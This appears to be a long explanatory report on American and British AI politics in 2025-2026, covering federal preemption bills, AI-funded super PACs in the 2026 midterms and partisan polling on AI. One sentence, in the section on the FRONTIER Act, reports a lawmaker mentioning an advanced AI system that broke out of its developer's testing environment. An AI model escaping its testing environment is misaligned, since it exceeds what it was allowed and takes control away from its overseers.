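In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Blackburn released her own draft that month, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, and it included the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill to protect performers' voices and likenesses, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

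Trump's allies kept arguing about AI. In May, Sacks and other technology investors persuaded him to drop a planned executive order on advanced AI, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). In early June he signed one that set up voluntary evaluation of the most advanced models, although the allies who had written to him in May had asked for mandatory testing and approval.

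### An offer in exchange for preemption

The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state laws and offered nothing in return. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that offered safety rules in return. It would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train the most powerful models to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Companies would have had to plan for catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

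| Proposal | State laws it would override | What AI companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | Nothing new |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Most AI laws in states that took the new broadband money, for five years | Nothing new |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on how companies develop AI models, for three years | Publish safety plans and submit to audits |
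| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Publish safety plans, submit to audits and report incidents |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | The same, plus rules on AI that helps to build AI |

Some members of the 2025 coalition rejected the June draft outright. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it a "disastrous proposal", and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year preemption of state laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety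 group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

After seven weeks of changes, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a threshold that only a few companies reach. It leaves states free to protect minors and to regulate the people and businesses that use AI. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

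Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose colleagues had helped to sink the 2025 compromise, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it a step in the right direction, Samuel Hammond praised it as light-touch, and Anton Leicht, the sceptic of mass movements, called it a good bill. Rep. Lori Trahan's office chose these quotations for *What They're Saying*, but several of the people quoted also asked for changes. The offer had separated groups mainly concerned with catastrophe, which stood to gain federal audits, from groups that wanted states to keep all their powers. Food companies had similarly divided the campaign for labels on genetically modified food in 2016.

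After Democrats won Congress, Trahan published an outline on 19 November under which state laws stronger than the federal one would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. House Democrats can pass the bill without Obernolte, but it needs at least four Republican votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature. Obernolte is a leading Republican voice on AI, and his support would make it easier for Republican senators to vote yes. Trump wants state laws overridden, so the revision removes most of what he would gain by signing.

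Other cross-party bills are more modest or have different aims. In the autumn of 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing of the most advanced systems and a ban on AI companions for minors. Neither has become law. Limits on sales of advanced chips to China have better prospects, since both Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, support adding them to this year's defence bill. Competition with China is the usual argument against regulating AI, but in this case it is an argument for limits.

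In November 2026 a cross-party group of House members also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats and one Republican. More than two dozen members have joined. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. The Climate Solutions Caucus had far more members at its peak and passed no climate law, so the new caucus's size is a poor guide to what it will achieve.

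### The case for one national rule

Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, says the industry wants preemption as a means to rules that a company can follow in all 50 states. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, he cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do it. He argued that large companies can pay lawyers to sort this out, but small ones may withdraw from some states (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

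The libertarian Cato Institute also objects on democratic grounds. Companies do not build a separate AI model for each state, so a law passed in California or New York can govern people in Texas who had no say in it. This objection is stronger against rules for building models than against, for example, a state's ban on fake sexual images.

The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the estimate depends on that assumption. Some of the industry's leading investors funded a super PAC, Leading the Future, to elect members of Congress who would pass a single national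 rule.

Supporters of preemption also argue that conflicting rules would help China overtake American companies. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation replied in 2025 that all conservatives wanted to beat China and disagreed only about how. Fiefia, who debated Schruers in December, accepted part of the industry's case. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. But he thinks a three-year freeze is too long for a technology that changes so fast, and he plans to reintroduce his Utah bill on advanced AI while Congress does nothing.

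Sacks made a more personal charge in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems that companies like his were building. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. On this view, Anthropic frightens the public so that governments will impose costs that it can afford but smaller rivals cannot.

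Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in reply a week later that the company preferred a national standard and had praised much of Trump's AI policy. It had supported SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models, but that law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

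The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, but it does not show that Anthropic's motives are purely public-spirited, since a company that sells itself as the careful one gains when voters worry about safety. Still, the campaign against the moratorium would have looked much the same without Anthropic. Sanders wanted to keep her state's powers and Bannon distrusts technology companies in general, so neither stood to gain from Anthropic's success. Sacks's charge probably did more damage as a signal to Republicans, because it gave them a reason to treat warnings about AI as one company's sales pitch.

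### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025, a few days after Sacks's post, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence demand for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supported developing it.

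Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, signed it, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry and Meghan signed too, as did Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. More than 100,000 other people later added their names.

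These signatories were better placed than Jeremy Rifkin's had been on cloning. Bannon has a large audience on the right and had already shown he would use it against an AI bill. The sentence was also short and hard to misread. But it left out who would enforce a ban, how an inspector would recognise superintelligence before it existed, and what would happen in China. Critics objected that the signatories did not know how to make superintelligence safe, and that stopping it might set off uncontrollable social changes. *AI #140*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, found this a strange reason to build it without that knowledge, though it credited White House adviser Sriram Krishnan with asking some of the right questions.

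The statement showed that asking for a ban was respectable in both parties. But it gave legislators nothing to vote on, and the people who made it famous did not hold elected office. Members of Congress who agree with Bannon about superintelligence may still disagree with Rice about which agency should have the power to stop it.

### ControlAI at Westminster

ControlAI, a London nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, went to legislators first. Between late 2024 and May 2025 its staff briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It asked them to sign a short statement saying that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security, and that the government should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 legislators had signed, including Des Browne,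 a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment. The company had released a model before publishing full details of its tests.

ControlAI chose a demand that suited its audience. Labour had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour members who signed were asking the government to keep that promise. Conservatives could sign without accepting a new tax or a large new agency. The statement also mentioned the benefits of specialised AI in science and medicine, which made it harder to dismiss the signers as anti-technology.

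Signing carried little political risk, however. Browne and Goldsmith sit in the House of Lords and never face an election, and no party leader had told members to oppose the statement. Even if every signer sat at Westminster, they would make up less than a tenth of its members. An American senator who backs compulsory testing, by contrast, risks an industry-funded primary challenger.

Cross-party support also works differently in Britain. A government with a Commons majority as large as Labour's can pass a law without any opposition votes, so a campaign mainly has to persuade ministers. Conservative signatures can reassure ministers that the other side will not attack a bill, but cannot force them to introduce one. In September 2025 ministers signed a technology agreement with Trump and welcomed large investments from American AI companies. By the end of that year they had still not introduced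 the bill Labour had promised.

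## What did the 2026 elections do to AI groups that backed both parties?

Unlike the British peers who signed ControlAI's statement, members of Congress have to face voters. In 2026 they ran in the first American elections in which donors on both sides of the argument over AI spent heavily. The two largest networks want opposite rules for AI, but each has one fund for Democrats and another for Republicans. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

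### The crypto model

Both networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and their investors funded in the 2024 elections. Fairshake had one affiliate for Democrats and one for Republicans. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), it collected a huge sum, used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave the rest to allies or possible allies in both parties. Its advertisements seldom mentioned crypto and focused on whatever local voters cared about.

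Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The network spent about $40 million against him, and he lost. The next year Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital coins tied to the dollar. The Senate vote was 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour.

A fund like this influences politicians more than voters. Few Ohioans had strong views on crypto, but every senator could see who had paid for the advertisements. The two arms also let the same donors sound like Democrats in one district and Republicans in another, much as Humans First tried to do with separate left and right teams.

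Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, the AI industry's network, launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million and a plan to support both parties. It wants light regulation and federal preemption of stricter state laws. Its Democratic arm is Think Big, and its Republican arm is American Mission. It shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

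Public First started a few months later and wants stricter rules. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads its Democratic arm, the Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values (Citation Needed's *Public First*).

The industry's advertisements followed Fairshake's example. Fortune (2026) found that television spots and fliers from AI and crypto groups in the March Illinois primaries only occasionally mentioned either technology. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an American Mission advertisement that never mentioned AI. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican who won his nomination in a crowded field.

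### Where the money came from

Three households supplied almost all of Leading the Future's money. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The lead committee had received $75.98 million by 14 October and still had $23.82 million, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*. It had paid out $52 million, including $47 million to other committees, so adding up the committees' totals counts much of the money twice.

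Public First's money is harder to trace because most of it comes through its parent, the advocacy nonprofit Public First Action, which said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Anthropic is the only publicly known large donor. *The AI factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide (Gage, 2026), puts Anthropic's gifts at $40 million.

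Anthropic says that this money may not be used to influence federal elections. The restriction has limited effect, because a nonprofit that uses Anthropic's money for its other work can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. By 30 September, Public First Action had given about $23 million directly to the two party arms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's lead super PAC, and several Anthropic researchers gave six-figure sums (Transformer's *Public First*).

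The networks say they spent more than their official reports show. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. By 1 December, Public First's two arms had reported only about $26 million in spending for or against particular candidates. The rest presumably includes issue advertising and organising, which those reports leave out. The cryptocurrency group Fairshake spent $166 million in the same elections, so AI was still the smaller cause.

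### The fight over Alex Bores

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary for a safe seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him. Three other AI-focused committees, including Public First's, spent nearly $19 million to help him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores finished a close second in the June primary.

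Leading the Future's spending may not have decided the race between Bores and Micah Lasher. Observers had expected Lasher to win (Fortune 2026), and he also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores lost to another supporter of regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate: "I think they know they were not responsible for it" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*).

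Public First also fared badly in the race. Its Democratic arm reported spending $18.5 million on candidates over the whole cycle, $15 million of it on Bores (Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*). Excluding that $15 million, the Republican arm outspent the Democratic one by more than two to one.

Leading the Future lost support among its own donors because of the fight. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. By then Leading the Future looked less even-handed than its structure implied. According to Citation Needed, it spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.3 million supporting Democrats, $8.2 million attacking Bores, and nothing attacking any Republican.

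Both networks had better records in the other primaries. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, by the summer 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their nominations and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost, and Public First's only losing candidate was Bores. Those records are weak evidence of influence, because a group can choose candidates who are likely to win. Among the winners, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina is the most likely to have needed the help. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting her against a progressive challenger, and on the night of the March primary she led by little more than 1,000 votes (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*).

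### November, race by race

Both networks pulled back after the primaries. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Gage concludes that the Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost. The table lists the races she names and two contests decided in the primaries, alongside the spending that Public First's two arms reported.

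| Candidate | Party | Seat | Public First's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Democrat | New York 12 | $15.0 million | Lost primary |
| Valerie Foushee | Democrat | North Carolina 4 | $1.6 million | Won |
| Manny Rutinel | Democrat | Colorado 8 | $0.6 million, against his opponent | Won |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio 7 | $0.6 million | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania 7 | $0.3 million | Won |
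| Scott Wiener | Democrat | California 11 | None reported by the Democratic arm | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas 35 | $1.5 million | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama 2 | $1.0 million | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas 9 | $0.9 million | Lost |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida 25 | $0.9 million | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska, Senate | $0.3 million | Won |

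Gage's summary is right about these races but leaves out three Republicans. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* shows another $2.6 million for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah; Kevin Hern, who ran for the Senate in Oklahoma; and John Cowan. Maloy and Hern ran in strongly Republican territory. Public First counts ten winners among the 17 congressional candidates it backed, a better record than Gage's list of Republicans suggests.

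Two of the winners have worked on AI legislation. Wiener wrote SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, and Rutinel helped write Colorado's AI law. They give Public First experienced allies in the House, but both are Democrats.

Leading the Future had the opposite problem. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, by NDTV Profit's count, but it lost the three competitive races where it backed a Republican:

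- **South Carolina, Senate.** Two committees linked to the network spent about $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews by 51.1% to 46.7%.
- **Montana's 1st district.** Aaron Flint had about $590,000 of help and trailed by 51.5% to 45.7% when he conceded.
- **North Carolina's 1st district.** Laurie Buckhout conceded to Don Davis, the sitting Democrat, who led by about three points.

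In Florida's 25th district, each network backed the party it is less often associated with. The industry's Democratic arm supported Jared Moskowitz, the sitting Democrat, while the safety network's Republican arm spent about $860,000 supporting Singer and another $740,000 opposing one of his primary rivals. Moskowitz won by 51.5% to 46.4%. In Oklahoma, both networks backed Hern, with $808,341 from the safety side and $473,518 from the industry (Transformer's *OK Senate*), so neither can be sure that he feels indebted to it.

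### Making AI money toxic

Two other groups entered the elections to punish politicians for their ties to the industry. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that launched in June, gets its money from AI company employees, teachers' unions and other donors. In October it announced $1.2 million in spending against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). They were two Republicans, Jay Feely of Arizona and Flint, and Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democrat from Los Angeles. Guardrails Alliance later added Buckhout and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio to its targets.

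Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million on behalf of candidates who wanted more regulation. Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, founded it with Karthik Ganapathy. All six politicians it targeted were Republicans: Husted, Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas and four House members.

Every candidate either group targeted lost. Gage counts this as 11 for 11, but Husted was on both lists, so ten people lost. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had targeted two years earlier.

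Fairshake sought to make politicians afraid of opposing an industry, while these groups want them to fear its support. In theory a Republican can escape attack by refusing the industry's money, so the threat could work on both parties, but the groups differ in how closely they are tied to the Democrats. Tomorrow Together is openly Democratic and wants its party to be identified with the issue. Guardrails Alliance will attack a Democrat, but Gomez's defeat moved the seat further left because his opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that its sister organisation, Guardrails Action, also wrote to candidates in October with other progressive groups, threatening "active, mobilized opposition" to those who refused to commit to safety rules.

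Neither group offers Republicans much for adopting its position on AI. Public First at least spent money to support Ricketts and Maloy. At best, Guardrails Alliance will not campaign against a Republican. A Democratic group that gains from running against Republicans on AI also has little reason to praise one who agrees with it.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry on 40 of them. Almost half the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts differ slightly but show the same pattern. Goldman Sachs told investors the next morning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity, according to Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*.

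Ballot questions carry no party label, so a Republican in Ohio could vote against a data centre without helping a Democrat. Given how lopsided the result was in a state Trump won easily, many Republicans must have done so. The nuclear freeze campaign had the same advantage with its ballot questions in 1982.

In 2026 Democrats were better at linking the ballot issue to candidates. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and Brown campaigned on unease about data centers in Ohio. But most local fights over data centers are about electricity, water, noise and land. They give a campaign for safety tests on advanced models a sympathetic public, but the winners have no obvious obligation to support it.

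### What the wave hides

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and nine Senate seats, so nearly any group that spent against Republicans in close races would have a good record. The same national swing may explain the losses of Republicans backed by Public First. De La Cruz and Mealer lost in Texas districts that Republican legislators had redrawn in 2025 to win. Hashim expects the result to help AI legislation but thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures.

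A fair test would compare each candidate with similar candidates who got no AI money. Analysts could subtract Trump's 2024 margin from the Republican margin in each race, then check whether Republicans backed by Public First did better by this measure than other Republicans in similar seats. Graham, the industry's candidate, had a margin in South Carolina about 22 points smaller than Trump's. Ricketts, Public First's candidate, beat the independent Dan Osborn by 6.6 points in a state Trump won by about 20, a margin roughly 14 points smaller than Trump's.

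That comparison favors Public First, but the two races differed in almost everything else, including the kind of opponent. Averaging the results of the eight Republicans Public First supported would not solve the problem. Candidates often finish three or four points from what their district's past votes predict, so the average would be uncertain by more than a point. A few hundred thousand dollars of advertising in a general election probably shifts the result by less than that. The networks may also have chosen to help candidates who were already doing well or already in trouble.

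A network could test whether its spending changes votes by pairing similar districts before the next election and randomly choosing one from each pair to receive the money. Donors would dislike leaving half of their favored candidates without help. A cheaper test would advertise in randomly chosen parts of one state and compare the vote there with the vote elsewhere.

These groups also want the candidates they back to vote their way in Congress, and the early signs are poor for the industry. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out for state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. It is also unclear whether Hern will vote as Public First wants. Roll-call votes in 2027 will make it possible to compare members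 who had a network's help with colleagues who had similar records but no such help.

### The Republicans who are left

Several Republicans who might have supplied the four votes that Senate Democrats still need are gone. Susan Collins, who cosponsored the amendment against the moratorium on state AI laws, lost in Maine. Despite her position on the moratorium, a pro-AI group had spent $810,000 to help her keep her seat. Public First faced much the same problem as the Climate Solutions Caucus after 2018, because more than half of the money it spent on Republicans went to four candidates who lost.

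Ricketts is Public First's most useful remaining partner in the Senate. In December 2025 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a bill to keep the most advanced AI chips from China. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, who all opposed the moratorium, were not up for election. But Paul has blocked the Kids Online Safety Act and generally dislikes new regulation, so a senator who votes against preemption may also vote against a licensing law. In the House, Maloy has proposed legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

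Hashim expects more Republicans to break with Trump now that he has led them to a heavy defeat, and thinks a law with mandatory testing could pass early in 2027. But Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, says "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and tells advocates to build a broad coalition. That is sound advice, but his group gains if the advocates fail, and it needs far fewer senators to block a bill than they need to pass one.

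The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives the best chance of success to measures that already have supporters in both parties, such as children's online safety and limits on chip exports. Those measures suit Ricketts but would leave out most of what Public First wants from developers of advanced AI.

### Plans for 2028

All four groups say they will carry on. Leading the Future ends the cycle with just over $20 million and calls its work a "multi-cycle effort", though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports Carson's prediction that politicians in both parties would have to take a critical stance on technology in 2028. Public First therefore still has a reason to pay for a Republican arm.

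Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic". Tomorrow Together is starting with $1.1 million of research into how Democrats should talk about AI, and Flaherty thinks the party has already taken the lead on an issue that was "a jump ball" at the start of the cycle (Riccardi, in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). Riccardi says some Republicans have moved away from Trump's position, especially Ron DeSantis, who may run for president. If DeSantis or somebody like him won the nomination, a strategy that relies on Republicans being the industry's party would be much less effective.

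The Democrats have not agreed on a policy either. Progressives want moratoriums on data centres and protection for workers, some members would start with disclosure rules, and others want independent audits of advanced models. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes a party insider as saying, "It's just various tribes warring in the dark." A group that ties itself to the party will have to choose among these positions.

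In November, the Democratic National Committee also presented a rule that requires candidates who want to join the official presidential primary debates to disown certain advertisements that super PACs and advocacy nonprofits buy for them or against their rivals. The rule could affect the Democratic arms of both AI networks. It does not cover advertisements aimed only at a Republican, so Tomorrow Together could repeat its 2026 campaign unchanged.

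## Are voters dividing by party over AI?

In a New York Times/Siena survey of 8–13 September, two months before the election, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). Democrats led on every other issue in the survey. Rob Flaherty of Tomorrow Together nevertheless thinks Democrats took the lead on AI during 2026. Fewer voters had an opinion on which party would handle AI better (82%) than on which would handle immigration better (97%), according to El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*.

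Polls on AI measure at least four things: how worried people are, whether they want rules, whether they trust the government to make them, and how much the issue affects their vote. Republicans and Democrats hold similar views on specific rules, and by June 2025 they had become equally worried. The party that used to trust the government more to make the rules now trusts it less, and Democrats are much more likely to say that AI matters to their vote.

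### Worry

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center 2026). The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

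That total stayed steady while opinion within each party changed. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51% (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Republicans may have become less concerned partly because their party was back in the White House. But party loyalty doesn't fully explain the changes, because Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points under a Democratic president between 2021 and 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

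Polls from 2026 suggest that the parties may be separating again, this time with Democrats more worried. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In September, AI executives had called for a slowdown and Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", had resisted one. Party cues could explain the wider gap, but so could differences between the two pollsters' samples.

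Polls on human extinction also show a growing gap between the parties, but they are similarly hard to compare. In July 2023, three in four Democrats and Republicans alike thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). In April 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI *will* threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). By October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a "high risk" of extinction from AI in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The gap grew from zero to 7 points and then 16, but each question set a higher bar than the one before. Only repeating the 2023 wording would show how much opinion has moved.

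In the same October poll, majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems and eliminate many jobs. But 66% of Democrats and only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that it would increase economic inequality, an issue that divided the parties long before AI. Similarly, AP-NORC found that Republicans cared more about growing the economy and competing with China, and Democrats more about limiting environmental harm.

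Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, explain how a new issue gets drawn into old disputes. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early bills won support from both parties partly because their sponsors could choose which existing policy area to place AI in, and avoided the most divisive ones. Sponsors had less room to do this as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party, lobbying became better organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Only about 2% of the invited legislators responded to the survey, and all the bills studied became law, so the study offers less evidence on why other bills failed.

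### Rules

Support for specific rules differs least by party. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the standards. Support for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72% to 61%) and national-security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%). Only 20% of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

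The institute's wording probably raised support for mandatory standards. Its description of them mentioned stopping bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while its "no regulation" option put all the responsibility for illegal acts on users. The respondents also came from online panels that anyone can join, and only about 340 were Republicans. Still, a majority supported federal oversight under all eight wordings the institute tried, with support ranging from 59% to 78%.

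Polls that ask about regulation in general find wider gaps between the parties. In the April 2025 survey by Eichen's team, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict government regulation. The team reports that party made no significant difference once they accounted for ideology, race, age and other characteristics. But ideology is much of what separates the two parties, so a campaigner who needs Republican votes still has to persuade people with conservative views.

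The gap is wider still when pollsters ask people to judge the government's record. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said too little. By June and July the figures were 80% and 58% (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Republican figure is high given that "too little" is a criticism of an administration most Republicans support, while Democrats have an extra, partisan reason to give that answer.

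Majorities in both parties still favour federal regulation of AI, but poll questions have changed too much since 2023 to show a reliable trend by party. In the July 2023 poll, 56% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not, and Axios described majorities in both parties as favouring federal regulation.

### Why trust changed sides

Trust has moved most clearly with the presidency. Pew asked Americans in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in February 2026 how much confidence they had in the government and in companies to handle AI well. These are the shares with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026):

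| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The reversal had come by March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, when 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Among Democrats, 54% trusted the European Union to do so.

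Answers to a question about "the U.S. government" depend partly on who is running it. Republicans who wanted strict AI rules in 2024 had to imagine Biden's officials writing them, and Democrats who want the same rules today have to imagine Trump's, so either group's answers could change with the president even if their views on AI did not. For decades, general trust in the federal government has risen among a president's supporters and fallen among opponents. Pew's question on worry about AI mentions no official or institution, so a change of president gives people less reason to answer it differently.

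Opinion of the companies moved in the same direction, though less far, even though their ownership did not change in 2025. By then, several AI investors, including David Sacks, had become prominent allies of Trump. In an Axios Harris poll in May 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year (The Washington Times, 2026).

Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about AI when poll questions name politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation, and 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was still the smallest on any issue in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

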